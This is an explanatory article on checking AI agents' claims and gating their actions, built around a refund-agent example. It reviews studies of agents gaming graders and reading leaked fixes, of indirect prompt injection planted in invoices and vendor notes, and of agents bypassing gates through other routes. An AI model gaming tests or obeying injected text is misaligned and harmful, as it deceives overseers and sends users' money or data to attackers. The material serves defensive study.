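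The shop faces the same question on a smaller scale. Its developers could prove that the refund code never returns more than any order's recorded price. If a customer paid 240 euros but someone entered 420 in the order record, the proof would still hold and the shop could refund 180 euros too much.

### Reading the result back

Most claims by agents are about the state of a database, and the direct way to check them is to look there. A *system of record* is the database or register that an organisation treats as authoritative. For a refund, that is the payment provider's ledger. Reading the state back means querying the ledger after the action and comparing the result with what the action should have produced.

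The tool's reply is a poor substitute. "Success" may mean only that the provider has queued the request, or that the connection didn't fail. Like the forged confirmations on the test websites, the reply is a claim from another piece of software. When the agent reports "refund issued", it is only repeating that claim.

To read back the 240-euro refund, the shop's code could record the expected result before the tool call: one refund on this order, for 240 euros, to the card used for payment, with the status "paid". After the call, the code queries the ledger and compares each field. The code should run the query itself, because an agent's report of what the ledger shows is only another claim. It should also search by order number. If it looks up only the refund that the tool reported, it will miss a second one that the agent issued by mistake. If the status is still "pending", the accurate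 report is "requested, not yet paid", and the code should check again the next day.

A pass establishes that the ledger contained those values at that time. It is the most useful check for routine agent work, since it costs little and tests the outcome directly. It can still mislead in several ways:

- The expected result may itself be wrong. After the typo that sent a new address to account 132, reading back account 132 would show the new address and appear to confirm the change. The code has to take the account number from the customer's own request.
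- The query may reach a copy of the database that lags behind the original.
- The record may not match the world. The provider may show "paid" while the customer's bank has returned the money because she closed the account.
- The agent may have written the record. If it can mark orders as lost, the check has to go to the carrier.

### Tests that the agent did not write

Sometimes the claim is about how something behaves. If the shop asks a coding agent to write the code for partial refunds, the developers can run the code on sample orders whose correct refunds they already know, since no ledger records whether it works. Passing on 30 sample orders shows only that the code gave the right answer for those 30. A proof would cover every order, but the tests may leave out a case such as an order with a voucher and two currencies. Someone other than the agent should write the tests, because an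 agent that misunderstood the task may repeat its mistake in both the code and the tests.

An agent can also pass a test without doing the task. In 2025, CAISI, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation at the US standards institute NIST, searched its own evaluation logs for such cases and sorted them into two kinds. In *solution contamination*, the agent obtains information it would not have in the real setting, such as a published answer. In *grader gaming*, the agent satisfies the automatic scorer without doing what the evaluator intended. For example, the evaluator may want a fault fixed, but the scorer checks only whether certain tests pass.

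Successful cases were rare. Across 498 programming tasks, CAISI found five in which OpenAI's o4-mini passed with changes that would not have worked as real fixes, and two in which o3 had looked at a later version of the code that already contained the fix. Attempts were much more common. On 40 security challenges, all 14 models tried to guess the answer at least once, and none succeeded. CAISI used a language model to search the logs, which may have missed some cases, and had people confirm each successful one. All the models date from 2025 or earlier, and more capable agents may succeed more often. For example, GPT-5 found answers online more often than its predecessor, o3.

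One simple protection is to restore the original tests before grading. The scoring system did this on the programming tasks, so agents that had edited the tests gained nothing. A shop can get the same protection by keeping its tests where the agent has no permission to write. It can also test the fix on sample orders the agent has not seen and have someone read the changed code, which would expose a fix that only suppresses the error. These cases could not be identified from the scores alone, so CAISI could count them only because it had kept the logs and gone back to read them.

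### Whether the cited page supports the sentence

Agents that search the web and write research reports attach a link to many of their sentences, so a reader can open the page and see whether it supports the sentence. *Cited but Not Verified* (Onweller, Lumer and colleagues, 2026) measured how often the linked pages supported the sentences, for 14 models on 130 research questions. A parser paired each sentence with its link, and a program then opened the page. A language model judged whether the page was on the same topic as the sentence, and then whether it supported the specific facts, numbers and dates.

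| Model | Link works | Page is on topic | Page supports the facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 98.7% | 95.7% | 76.8% |
| GPT-5.4 | 100.0% | 93.7% | 47.7% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 94.1% | 80.7% | 48.5% |
| GPT-5 Mini | 99.3% | 87.4% | 38.9% |

A true sentence can fail the last test if its link is wrong, because Onweller and colleagues counted a sentence as unsupported if the page contradicted it, did not mention the fact, or left the judge uncertain. When a link came at the end of a passage, they applied it to every preceding sentence that had no link of its own, which is stricter than some writers would intend. They compared only 50 to 100 of the judge's decisions with their own reading. The differences between models are therefore probably more reliable than the absolute percentages.

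Other measurements differ widely. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026) cites one benchmark in which the cited page supported the claim for 78% to 94% of citations, depending on the system, and another in which the best system scored 65% for citation quality. These studies used different questions and scoring rules, so they don't give a single rate for AI research reports, but each found that a fair share of citations fail even in the better systems. Links nearly always lead to a real page on the right subject, so confirming that much doesn't show that the page supports the claim.

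When Onweller and colleagues allowed longer searches by raising the maximum number of tool calls from 2 to 150, the share of supported sentences fell from 79% to 17% for GPT-5.4 and from 80% to 58% for Claude Opus 4.6. The shares of working links and relevant pages stayed above 92%. The researchers attribute the decline to information overload, meaning that the model mixes up facts from too many pages, but their experiment doesn't establish the cause. Longer searches might also produce longer passages that rest on one link, and the rule for assigning links would then count more sentences as unsupported.

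In the refund case, the agent might write "the carrier has confirmed the loss" and link to the tracking page. The link works and the page is for the right parcel, but it shows "delayed at depot". Comparing the claim with the page would reveal this mismatch, but it wouldn't show whether the page itself is accurate.

### Expert judgement

When no record, test or source settles a claim, an expert in the field has to assess it. Their approval means that they found no fault, and its reliability depends on how long they looked and how much they understood. Infobae reports that Kevin Buzzard, a number theorist at Imperial College London, went through 30 of OpenAI's manuscripts in his own specialism and found only seven relevant. Álvaro Lozano-Robledo of the University of Connecticut was overwhelmed by the list of abstracts alone, which was about 40 pages long. Another mathematician could not understand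 a paper on one of his favourite problems, and Roland Bauerschmidt of New York University said that he would probably have deleted some of the manuscripts if a stranger had emailed them to him.

Expert judgement comes last in this order because it is slow and people disagree, but the other checks can't replace it. A Lean proof does not show that a result is new or interesting. The Clay Mathematics Institute, which offers a million dollars for the Riemann hypothesis, still listed it as unsolved two days after Alpöge's release. The institute's rules require publication, a wait of at least two years and general acceptance by mathematicians.

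The stronger checks also depend on someone's earlier judgement in choosing the formal statement, expected ledger entry, sample orders or authoritative source. At the shop, someone who knows the carrier set the rule that a parcel counts as lost after ten days without a scan. In the week after Christmas, she may know that ten days means only a backlog. Asking her about the rule once takes far less of her time than asking about every parcel, and time for checking is usually short.

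### How an unchecked claim becomes an accepted fact

A claim that nobody checks can gain authority as it passes between agents and records. Suppose that on Monday the refund agent sees no scan on a parcel for six days and saves the note "parcel probably lost". Overnight, a routine that condenses the agent's notes shortens this to "parcel lost". On Tuesday a second agent, which claims compensation from carriers, reads the condensed note and sets the order record to "lost". On Wednesday the refund rule reads the order record and permits the payment. On Thursday a manager asks whether the parcel is really lost, and the first agent cites the order record, which is based on its own note.

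Nobody obtained new evidence after Monday. If the shop ran a read-back on Thursday, it would still pass, because the order record does show "lost".

*Autonomous Research Agents* (2026), a survey of AI systems that do scientific work, treats every reused memory as a claim, because an agent that acts on a stored fact assumes that the fact is still true and came from a sound source. The survey says that qualifiers such as "probably" can be lost during consolidation, the step that merges and shortens notes, so that a cautious finding becomes a flat statement with no record of the change. *Stored Is Not Supported* (2026) gives an example of consolidation in which a background routine makes a user's unverified instruction part of a permanent profile.

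A memory can also become wrong without its wording changing. *Memories That Outlive Their Reasons* (2026) considers verdicts that were right when the agent stored them but depended on something that later changed elsewhere. For example, the shop may have a correct note that an account belongs to the customer because her bank confirmed it in March. If she closes the account in May, nothing in the agent's memory shows that the reason for the note no longer holds.

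When agents pass claims to each other, repetition can lead them to agree on something false. *From Spark to Fire* (2026) formally defines this outcome. It uses each agent's probability of adopting a single falsehood, m, in a given round of conversation to derive S(t), a measure of how far m has spread through the system by round t. The system has reached *false consensus* when S(t) rises above a set threshold and stays there for a required number of rounds. *Collective Hallucination in Multi-Agent LLMs* (2026) describes how this happens without any agent lying. One agent makes an unsupported claim, others repeat and endorse it, and confidence in the claim grows although the evidence has not changed. If three agents agree because they read the same note, their agreement counts as only one piece of evidence.

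Discussion can also help. In *When Truth Is Distributed* (2026), honest agents that each held part of the evidence pieced together facts that none of them had alone. But when one agent with key evidence lied, the group often failed, and honest agents could keep passing on the falsehood after the liar had left. Adding observers without evidence of their own reduced agreement on the false answer but left the group uncertain rather than correct. *False Belief Dissemination, Persistence and Mitigation in Multi-Agent Social Networks* (2026) describes the final step, citing back, in which honest agents remember and republish false claims that fabricators have planted in messages and in articles on a simulated web, and the republished versions then serve as further evidence. Both experiments involve deliberate liars, so they are better evidence of how a falsehood can persist than of how often ordinary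 mistakes do.

### Twenty claims at 98%

Small error rates add up when a conclusion depends on many claims being true. Suppose a report rests on twenty claims, each 98% likely to be true. If the errors are independent, the chance that all twenty are true is 0.98²⁰, or about 67%, so about one such report in three contains at least one false claim. For a 95% chance that all twenty are true, each claim would have to be about 99.7% likely to be true. If a check catches nine in ten false claims and someone corrects them, each claim becomes 99.8% likely to be true, and the chance that the whole report is correct rises to 96%.

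Agents' errors are often not independent, because several claims may come from the same misread page. The chance that all twenty claims are true could then be anywhere from 60%, if no report ever contains more than one error, to 98%, if the claims are always all true or all false. The average is 0.4 false claims per report in every case, but when errors share a cause, fewer reports contain any and those that do contain several. For example, OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts because of one sign error. It could withdraw them together because it knew which results depended on the faulty one.

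### Labels, promotion and expiry

The remedy is to store each claim with its status and its *provenance*, a record of its source and what it was derived from. Monday's entry for the parcel might look like this.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Claim | The carrier has lost the parcel for this order |
| Status | Unchecked |
| Source | Carrier's tracking page, which the refund agent read on Monday at 09:10 |
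| Derived from | No scan for six days |
| Check needed | No scan for ten days, or written confirmation from the carrier |
| Who may promote it | The shop's tracking program, or a member of the claims team |
| Valid for | 24 hours after the check |

Ordinary code should fill in the status and source when the agent saves a claim, because any label the agent writes is itself a claim that needs checking. Every new claim starts as unchecked, however confident its wording.

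Only a named program or person may then mark the claim as verified, and only after running the stated check. Neither the agent that made the claim nor another agent that has only read it may do so. This rule would have stopped the unverified claim about the parcel on Tuesday, because the compensation agent would not have been allowed to set the order record to "lost".

When an agent combines or summarises claims, the result should take the status of the weakest one. *Ground Truth First* (2026) describes Veracium, a memory library for agents that applies this rule. Veracium never lets an agent assert a fact that only a third party supports, and shows such a fact, if at all, in a section marked unverified. Text that mixes trusted and third-party content gets the third party's trust level. This last rule also proved necessary in practice, when the library's first production user ran Veracium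 on a real mailbox and found that summaries could make third-party content look trustworthy.

The label also has to list what the claim depends on, so that when one fact changes, everything that depends on it can be marked unchecked. If the carrier finds the parcel, the claim that it was lost, the claim for compensation and the permission to refund should all return to unchecked. Searching for matching text would miss some of them because, as *From Agent Traces to Trust* (2026) points out, bad information can continue to influence an agent after the wording has changed. In the main setting of *Memories That Outlive Their Reasons*, an agent whose memory recorded these dependencies was nearly as safe as one that rechecked everything, and made 37% fewer verification calls. That result depends on how completely the agent or program that writes the memory records the reasons for each claim. If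 it leaves one out, the claim will stay marked as verified even after that reason stops being true.

Giving a claim an expiry date protects against changes that nobody reports. How long the claim stays valid should depend on how fast its subject can change, perhaps a day for a parcel's location and much longer for the price of a completed order. When a claim expires, the shop marks it as unchecked again and can keep the old entry as history.

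An agent can use an unchecked claim in much of its work, such as deciding where to look next, drafting a reply or asking the customer a question, but not as the basis for an action that the shop can't undo. Before such an action, the shop's code looks up every claim that the proposal depends on and holds the action if any of them is unchecked or expired. On Monday it would find "the carrier has lost the parcel" still unchecked after six days without a scan, so it would hold the 240 euros and look at the tracking record again on Friday.

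## The gate between a proposed action and its execution

The code that holds the 240 euros until someone has checked the parcel is a small gate at the commitment point. A gate gives little protection if the agent can reach the payment provider by another route, or if a well-worded request can change whether the gate allows the payment, so its designers have to rule out both.

### From proposal to record

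Handling a proposal takes five steps: propose, normalise, decide, execute and record. The agent proposes the refund as a structured request that names an operation, an order, an amount and an account. The gate then normalises the request by rewriting it in a standard form, because a model can express the same action in many ways. *Faramesh* (Fatmi, 2026) gives the example of one request to "deploy" a payments service to "prod" and another to "release" it to "production". Both take the same standard form, so a rule about deployments to production covers both. The gate also discards the agent's reasons for the action, so they can't influence the decision.

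Next the gate computes a *hash* of the standard form, a short string that changes if any field changes. It compares the standard form with the policy and the current state of the shop's records, then returns permit, deny or defer (wait for a person). The program that executes refunds accepts only a signed permission containing the same hash. The gate records the hash, the decision, the time and the policy version, along with a hash of the previous entry. If someone alters an old entry, it no longer matches the hash stored in the next one. The shop can later run old requests through a new policy to see which decisions would change.

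If normalising fails to give two equivalent requests the same form, a rule may cover only one of them. Normalising may also give different actions the same form, which can cause the gate to block a legitimate one. Faramesh executes only one action per hash to prevent duplicates, so two separate 20-euro refunds to one customer would look like a repeat unless the standard form included the order number.

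Fatmi tested the gate on a single workstation. Half of the decisions took less than 2.2 milliseconds and 95% took less than 9.6. None of 10,000 attempts to call a tool directly succeeded, and a million duplicate requests produced no double execution. The coverage he reports for normal operation, 0.9993, is hard to reconcile with these zeros. He defines coverage as one minus the share of attempts that ran without a valid permission, so taken literally, the figure means that seven in 10,000 ran without one. He attributes the gap to faults and malformed requests that the test program introduced. These are a developer's tests of his own product, and they measure how the gate handles requests, not how much useful work an agent gets done behind it.

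### What the gate guarantees

Bhattarai and Vu give a formal version with three steps: propose, decide and execute. They define a gate's vocabulary and rules as F = (A, T, P, σ). A is a finite set of action types, so the shop's agent might have "look up order", "refund" and "reply to customer" and nothing else. T gives each parameter a type, such as an amount in euros. P is a set of policy predicates, which are conditions that are either true or false, such as "this account paid for the order". The authorisation function σ applies them:

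σ : A × T × Context → {allow, deny}

The gate takes an action type, its parameters and the context, including who is asking and in which session, and returns one of two answers. Neither answer is "ask someone", so Bhattarai and Vu treat a person's confirmation as a separate action that must come before the proposed one.

The theorem states that no sequence of model outputs can cause an action to run if the action is outside A or if σ denies it. This requires that σ be deterministic (the same inputs always give the same answer), that every action pass through σ, and that no language model take part in the decision.

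The result follows almost directly from these conditions, since every action must go through σ and no action that σ denies can run. The theorem is useful in practice as a list of what to build and test. It covers only execution, so the agent can still propose a refund of 10,000 euros every minute, or tell the customer that her money is on its way when the gate has just refused the payment. The theorem also does not guarantee that the agent will recover from a refusal and finish the task.

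A model's errors are most likely to re-enter through the context. For example, σ may allow a refund based on an order status that the agent itself set incorrectly. The theorem still holds in that case, because σ allowed the refund.

Bhattarai and Vu also propose that a gate should let no forbidden calls execute, block fewer than 5% of legitimate actions, reduce task success by less than 10%, and make a typical decision in under 50 milliseconds. They report no measurements against these targets, but the targets are a reasonable standard for judging systems that other researchers have built and measured.

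### Three rules for a refund

Suppose the shop expands its earlier refund rule into three for the gate, which applies the first one that fits:

1. Refuse a refund that would bring the total repaid on an order above the price the customer paid.
2. Permit a refund of up to 250 euros to the account that paid, if the shop's tracking program has marked the order as lost.
3. Escalate every other refund to a member of staff.

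| The agent proposes | The gate finds | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| 240 euros to the customer's account | She paid 240 euros from this account, the shop has repaid nothing, and the order is marked as lost | Permit (rule 2) |
| 420 euros to the customer's account | She paid only 240 euros | Refuse (rule 1) |
| 240 euros to her sister's account | The sum is right, but this account did not pay | Escalate (rule 3) |

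The agent supplies the order number, the amount and the account, and the gate looks up everything else. *NOMOS* (Yu, Kim and Choi, 2026) describes such a gate, which builds its facts only from tool results and the user's messages. If the refund agent adds "I have confirmed the loss with the carrier", that claim does not affect the gate's decision.

The shop must also decide what happens when the gate breaks. If the payment ledger doesn't respond, the gate can't apply the first rule, and the safe choice is to hold the refund, which engineers call failing closed. Reddy, Challaram and Basu (2026), in *Reason Less, Verify More*, tested gates that do the opposite and let the original call run if they crash, so that bugs in the gates would not block legitimate work. That is defensible in a simulated airline, but a shop that did this with payments would let them through unchecked whenever the gate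 crashed.

### An approval for one payment

Suppose a member of staff phones the customer about the third request and agrees to pay the sister. If the software stores only "refund approved for this order", the agent could read a later email that appears to be from the customer and send the money to an account named in the email. The stored approval would cover that payment too, because it specifies neither the account nor the amount.

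The UT Austin slides tie the approval to a hash of the full request, the identity of the approver, an expiry time and a number that works only once. In their sample code, the approval lasts 15 minutes. Just before paying, the program hashes the request it is about to run and compares it with the hash the staff member approved. If the account or sum has changed, the hashes don't match and the program refuses to pay. It also refuses if the agent submits the approved request a second time, because the number has already been used.

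This protects whatever she approved, including a mistake. If her screen showed "refund to customer's sister" above a stranger's account number, the hash would still match, and the stranger would get the money. The screen therefore has to show her every field that the hash covers, and someone has to check that the account is the sister's.

### Instructions and data in one stream

An attacker can plant instructions in material that the agent reads while working, such as an invoice or a support ticket. This attack, called *indirect prompt injection*, is the main objection to the simpler design of putting the shop's rules in the model's instructions and trusting the model to apply them.

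Bhattarai and Vu argue that a model can't reliably keep such text apart from its real instructions. Trusted instructions and untrusted documents reach the model as a single stream of tokens, the small pieces of text it processes. The markers that label a passage as coming from the developer or the user are tokens too, so an attacker can imitate them. The model therefore has to judge from the content of a passage whether to obey it, and the attacker controls that content. They conclude that there is always some text with a non-zero probability of making the model treat untrusted material as an instruction. The same applies to a second model that reads the same stream to filter it.

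When programs pasted users' input into database commands, the database could run that input as part of the command. Programmers solved this by sending the command and the values separately. A gate gives an agent similar protection because the policy never passes through the model.

However, a non-zero probability may be very small. The proof is a sketch, and it gives no estimate of how often attacks succeed. Bhattarai and Vu acknowledge that training can lower the success rate. Yu and colleagues cite a rate of 1.9% on the AgentDojo benchmark for Meta SecAlign, a 70-billion-parameter model trained to ignore injected instructions. AgentDojo gives agents ordinary tasks in office work, banking, travel and team chat, and hides attacks in what they read. Yan and colleagues measured a rate of 3.5% for SecAlign in their own AgentDojo test. It also completed 88.7% of the tasks when there was no attack,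 the most of the seven defences they compared.

Whether a 1.9% success rate is low enough depends on who is trying. An attacker who could make 100 independent attempts at that rate would have an 85% chance of succeeding at least once. Real attempts aren't independent, since a message that fails once will probably fail again, but an attacker can also learn from failures. Bhattarai and Vu therefore seem right that training can't replace a gate for payments. Training still matters with a gate in place, because the shop's gate would permit a refund on the wrong customer's order if that order also happened to be lost. Only a better agent, or a check on the claim, would prevent that refund.

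### Fixed rules on each call

The shop's gate applies the same rules to every refund, however the agent arrived at it. *ActGov* (Zhang, Peng and colleagues, 2026) is a larger version for agents with many tools. It first limits the agent to the tools that the user's task needs. It then applies general prohibitions, such as a ban on outgoing actions that derive from injected content, and conditions that the agent must meet before acting, such as obtaining the user's approval.

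GPT-5.5 drafted these rules over ten rounds, with people reviewing them. A *solver*, a program that searches systematically for counterexamples, looked for cases where the rules would allow something the written security requirements forbid. The rules stayed fixed during the tests. But ActGov uses a language model to fill in some of the facts the rules refer to, such as whether an argument came from an untrusted source. If the model misjudges the source, ActGov can make a wrong decision, so it doesn't fully meet the third condition of Bhattarai and Vu's theorem.

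ActGov stopped every attack in the AgentDojo test with each of four agent models. With DeepSeek-v4-pro, it cut the share of successful attacks from 6.1% to zero, but also cut the share of ordinary tasks completed from 87.8% to 75.5%. The shop would accept that trade-off if one stolen payment cost far more than several unfinished requests. The drop in completed tasks exceeds Bhattarai and Vu's target of 10%, although ActGov stayed within that target with GPT-4o mini.

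In NOMOS, Yu and colleagues' gate, a model extracts candidate rules from an organisation's written policy, and ordinary code removes those that can't work. On AgentDojo's banking tasks with Gemma 4 26B, NOMOS reduced the share of attacks that succeeded from 46.5% to zero, but also reduced the share of tasks completed from 79.2% to 70.8%. On the airline tasks of tau2-bench, the customer-service benchmark, it reduced the share of data-changing calls that broke the policy from 66.3% to 2.6%.

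A gate can raise an agent's success rate. For the same airline tasks, Reddy and colleagues wrote four short rules that each read the database before the agent changes it. Without the rules, 78% of GPT-4o mini's failures left the database wrong without any tool reporting an error. Adding them raised its success rate from 29.6% to 42.0%, and a repeat with new runs gave nearly the same gain. GPT-5.2 improved from 61.2% to 71.6%, though that test wasn't repeated. The gates probably help because a forbidden cancellation ruins the task, while a refusal with a reason lets the agent try something else. They added little in a retail setting where the tools already enforced the rules.

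### Tracking where each value came from

A rule can also depend on the source of a parameter. *AgentCap* (2026) describes a banking policy that permits a payment the user asked for but rejects a recipient that the agent took from a document. To apply such a rule, the software has to track where the recipient came from.

CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues introduced in 2025, builds the whole agent around this question. One model sees only the user's request and writes a short program to carry it out. Another model reads untrusted text but can't call tools. An interpreter runs the program, tracks where each value came from, and checks a policy before every tool call. In Yan and colleagues' invoice example, the line naming account C would have no effect, because no step in the program reads a recipient from the invoice.

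CaMeL was secure in every published rerun, but the reruns differ on how much it reduces task completion. Yu and colleagues cite its headline result as 77% of tasks completed, compared with 84% for the undefended agent. In *Kairos* (2026), CaMeL completed between 26.5% and 40.4% of ordinary AgentDojo tasks, depending on the model, while at most 0.4% of attacks succeeded. *SecureClaw* (2026) reports that none of 629 attacks on CaMeL succeeded, but that it completed only 29 of 97 ordinary tasks, compared with 59 for the paper's own system. In the ActGov tests, CaMeL completed 18% to 31% of AgentDojo tasks and none on AgentDyn, a benchmark in which agents often have to follow legitimate instructions they find along the way.

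Each of these reruns comes from a group presenting a competing system, and the SecureClaw and ActGov groups adapted CaMeL's code to fit their tests. The headline figure therefore probably overstates how well CaMeL works with everyday models, and the reruns probably understate it. Still, CaMeL's design plausibly explains the zeros on AgentDyn, because a program written before the agent has read anything can't easily handle a task whose next step depends on what the agent reads.

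*The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) reports tests of CaMeL with and without its policy checks. Without the checks, some injections succeeded despite the division between the two models. With them, every attack failed, but usefulness fell sharply. The checks therefore seem to account for most of the protection and most of the lost usefulness. *Tracking Capabilities for Safer Agents* (2026) describes a successor that keeps a single ordinary agent and uses a programming language's type system to reject forbidden flows of data. It blocked every AgentDojo attack but one, with usefulness similar to CaMeL's. In the exception, the agent booked the right hotel but quoted a review that named the attacker's hotel, which the benchmark counts as a success for the attacker.

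PROVISO, Yan and colleagues' system, learns the relation between source and permission from examples. A small neural network takes the user's request, the external material, the proposed action and an alternative as input, estimates how each action would turn out, and chooses the better one to execute. In the invoice case, that could mean paying B when the agent has proposed paying C. This avoids much of the downside of refusing, because the bill still gets paid. With Gemma 4 31B, PROVISO completed 87.6% of ordinary AgentDojo tasks, and 0.28% of attacks succeeded.

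That is the best combination in the table below, but it depends on conditions that an organisation might not meet. Yan and colleagues trained the network on labelled outcomes from the same benchmark. On AgentDojo, they also ran both candidate courses of action to completion in a copy of the environment before choosing one, which few organisations could do for a bank transfer. They did not test attacks designed to defeat PROVISO. The gate theorem gives no guarantee here because a learned network makes the decision.

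| Defence | Benchmark and model | Attacks that succeeded | Ordinary tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| ActGov | AgentDojo, DeepSeek-v4-pro | 6.1% → 0% | 87.8% → 75.5% |
| ActGov | AgentDyn, DeepSeek-v4-pro | 8.6% → 0.7% | 76.7% → 60.0% |
| NOMOS | AgentDojo banking, Gemma 4 26B | 46.5% → 0% | 79.2% → 70.8% |
| CaMeL, as run for ActGov | AgentDojo, DeepSeek-v4-pro | 6.1% → 0% | 87.8% → 20.4% |
| PROVISO | AgentDojo, Gemma 4 31B | 0.28% with the defence | 87.6% with the defence |

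The rows can't be used to rank the defences, because the attacks succeeded against undefended agents between 6% and 47% of the time, so some defences had much more to stop than others. Results also depend on who runs the test. Progent, an earlier system with rules on tool names and arguments, let through 11.5% of attacks with one model in *Kairos*, 5.6% in Yu and colleagues' banking test, and none in *Bounded Agents* (2026).

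### Commit gates for several agents

When several agents work together, messages that are harmless individually can be harmful in combination. *Deny Without Disabling* (Zhang, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an access code, 1234. One agent contributes "12" and another "34", and a third joins them and proposes sending the code to someone who is not allowed to have it. A check that looks for the whole code in each message finds nothing.

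FlowReview puts a commit gate before execution that examines everything the agents have contributed. In 480 constructed cases with a forbidden use, checking the contributions separately allowed 413 of the actions, while checking them together allowed none. Both methods allowed 459 of 480 required uses. These cases show how the failure works but not how often it happens. When models wrote the messages themselves, the forbidden combination appeared in 3 of 60 pairs, and the gate blocked all three.

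Zhang, Lyu and colleagues also propose *authorisation-paired evaluation*, a stricter way of scoring gates. Each test contains a forbidden use and a required one in the same scenario. The score is C = (1 − D)A, where D is 1 if the forbidden use runs, A is 1 if the required use is completed, and each is otherwise 0. A gate that refuses everything or allows everything therefore scores zero. For the shop, the required use might be a refund to the customer's own account, and the forbidden use the same refund to a stranger's account.

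Under this scoring, a reviewer that only recognised sensitive kinds of data failed every pair. It usually withheld the forbidden item, but it could not tell it from the permitted one. A count of blocked attacks would have hidden this fault. Once the gate tied each permission to a particular item and enforced the decision in code, about 99% of pairs passed.

They then ran 24 scenarios derived from AgentDojo with Claude Sonnet 4.5. Without the gate, the forbidden action ran in 21 scenarios and the agents completed the user's task in 9. With the gate, the forbidden action never ran and the agents completed the task in 21. Completions rose because the benchmark fails a task if the agent also does something harmful, such as forwarding a private email after correctly booking a lunch, and the gate blocked those extra actions. The agents were no better at the work itself, since they made the exact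 tool call the task required in 5 scenarios both with and without the gate. In 4 scenarios the final state still broke a rule, even though the targeted action had not run.

### Wrong rules and false facts

A gate enforces its rules even when they are wrong. In the NOMOS tests, the model turned the instruction to authenticate the user before any action into a rule that blocked every tool, including the two needed for authentication, so no conversation could proceed. Of the 79 candidate rules for the airline, 37% had similar structural faults, and only 10 passed all the checks. Rules that people write can be poor too. One of Reddy and colleagues' four gates was right in all 161 of its refusals, but only 5% of another gate's refusals were right.

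Yu and colleagues found one such error by replaying the rules over old sessions from an agent without a gate. One rule would have refused 95.9% of the calls it applied to in runs that had ended well. A shop could replay its rules over last month's refunds before turning on its gate. This would show which legitimate refunds the rules would block, but it may not reveal a missing rule if nobody exploited the gap that month. ActGov's solver has a similar limit because it checks only for violations of written requirements.

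Rules also tend to work poorly outside the setting they were written for. Under the ActGov policy built for AgentDojo, agents completed only 10% of ordinary tasks on AgentDyn, compared with 60% under a policy built for AgentDyn. The AgentDojo policy still stopped all the attacks there, so it failed in the safer direction. The NOMOS banking policy, by contrast, let some attacks through. It allowed payments to anyone the account had paid before, and in 8 of 288 attacked runs the agent sent an injected payment to one of those people.

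A correct rule can still permit a harmful action if the facts it relies on are false. *PolicyGuide* (2026) reduces this risk by blocking every tool that changes data until tool results confirm each condition the policy sets for using that tool. A customer then can't get a refund just by saying that her parcel never came, though the check doesn't help if the carrier's record is wrong.

Tracking where data came from isn't always enough to catch a forged bill. If a user asks an agent to pay the bill in a certain file, and the account number appears only there, a genuine bill and a forged one have the same provenance. In this case NOMOS refused to pay even when the bill was genuine, while Progent sometimes paid the attacker. According to *The LLMbda Calculus*, CaMeL's developers treat such payments as outside what their system is meant to prevent. Somebody has to check the account number against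 a supplier register or ring the supplier.

### Other routes, later changes and small steps

The guarantee holds only if every action passes through the gate, and reading the policy won't show whether every action does. The UT Austin slides point out that a program which contacts an outside service directly isn't making a tool call, so the permission rules in the agent's software don't apply. The Replit agent could reach both the test system and the live database with the same credentials. The strongest protection is to give the payment credentials only to the program behind the gate, so the agent can't pay if it bypasses the gate. Even then, the gate doesn't cover tools that run on a model provider's servers.

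Circumstances can also change between the decision and the payment. If the gate permits the refund at 10:00 and a colleague refunds the same order by hand at 10:01, the agent's refund at 10:02 would be a duplicate. The UT Austin slides recommend rechecking the conditions immediately before execution and preparing a new request if anything has changed. Faramesh writes the policy version and a hash of the relevant state into each permission, and in Fatmi's tests none of 50,000 attempts with an outdated policy succeeded. A duplicate refund is still possible in the short interval between the last check and the payment, unless the shop locks the order during payment or the provider refuses a second refund.

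The customer needs the system to reject an outdated action and also take the correct one. In Zhang, Lyu and colleagues' test of changing policies, a single attempt at repair prevented the wrong action but didn't produce the one the new policy authorised. Having the system reread the current policy achieved both.

The shop's three rules also have a gap. Suppose a customer loses a parcel worth 400 euros and the agent proposes two refunds of 200 euros. Each is below the 250-euro limit, and together they don't exceed what she paid, so the gate permits both and no member of staff sees the 400-euro payout. The shop can close this gap by applying the limit to the total refunded on an order.

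More general remedies also require the gate to keep a record of earlier steps. *TraceGrant* (2026) gives each task an execution budget and checks every proposed effect against what remains of it. *AgentCap* checks whether a new action would complete a forbidden combination within a session. Such a gate has to link related steps. When Zhang, Lyu and colleagues spread one record over as many agents as possible, FlowReview had all the pieces but could not reconnect them in 19 of 168 cases. It let those proposals through because it had no object to match with a rule. A count that covers only one task or session would also miss ten refunds of 240 euros to the same customer in ten separate sessions. To catch those, the shop's gate would need a running total for each customer, kept where the agent can't change it.

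## What happens when people approve agents' actions

The shop's third rule sends some refunds to a member of staff, which protects the shop only if she notices when a request is wrong. In recent experiments, people in her position often failed to notice. Asking a person to approve actions is still among the most common safeguards. Wang, Li and Tian (2026), in *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem*, examined 21 agent products as of April 2026 and found that 15 let users approve or refuse individual actions while the agent works.

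### What the approver needs to know

Suppose the agent proposes the refund to the sister's account, and the staff member's screen shows "Refund 240 euros to account ending 4471?" To decide well, she needs to know what the customer asked for, whose account this is, who checked that the parcel is lost, what the shop has already repaid, and whether she could get the money back. The screen shows only the amount and the last four digits of the account number. She could look up the rest, but that would take a few minutes, and she can click "approve" in a second.

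Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026) argue in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* that an approver needs to know what the user allowed, what exactly is about to happen, and how earlier steps connect the two. A typical approval prompt covers only part of the second point. In their main example, a user asks an agent to reconcile supplier invoices and send the external auditor only the summary totals. Instructions planted in a vendor's note lead the agent to copy raw invoice rows into report.csv, which it then asks to send to the auditor. The tool, recipient and file name all look fine because the problem lies in how the agent made the file.

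Approval prompts from coding agents can be hard to read even when the action is simple. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) shows a prompt from OpenAI's Codex after a user asked it to replace a word in a file. The prompt displayed a line of shell code that checked for the file, made the edit and searched for the result, and it offered to stop asking about edits of that kind. Short commands can reveal even less. For example, a request to run a setup script shows the script's name but not the code inside it that the user is approving.

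In *How Agents Ask for Permission*, Michael and Roesner (2026) tried five commercial agents from two companies in May and June 2026. Four relied on frequent permission prompts at least some of the time. In ChatGPT's ordinary chat mode, the researchers found no way to turn the prompts off or approve actions in advance. Claude and Codex also appeared to use automated reviewers, which interrupted users less but gave them little insight into or control over the decisions.

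### Habituation and automation bias

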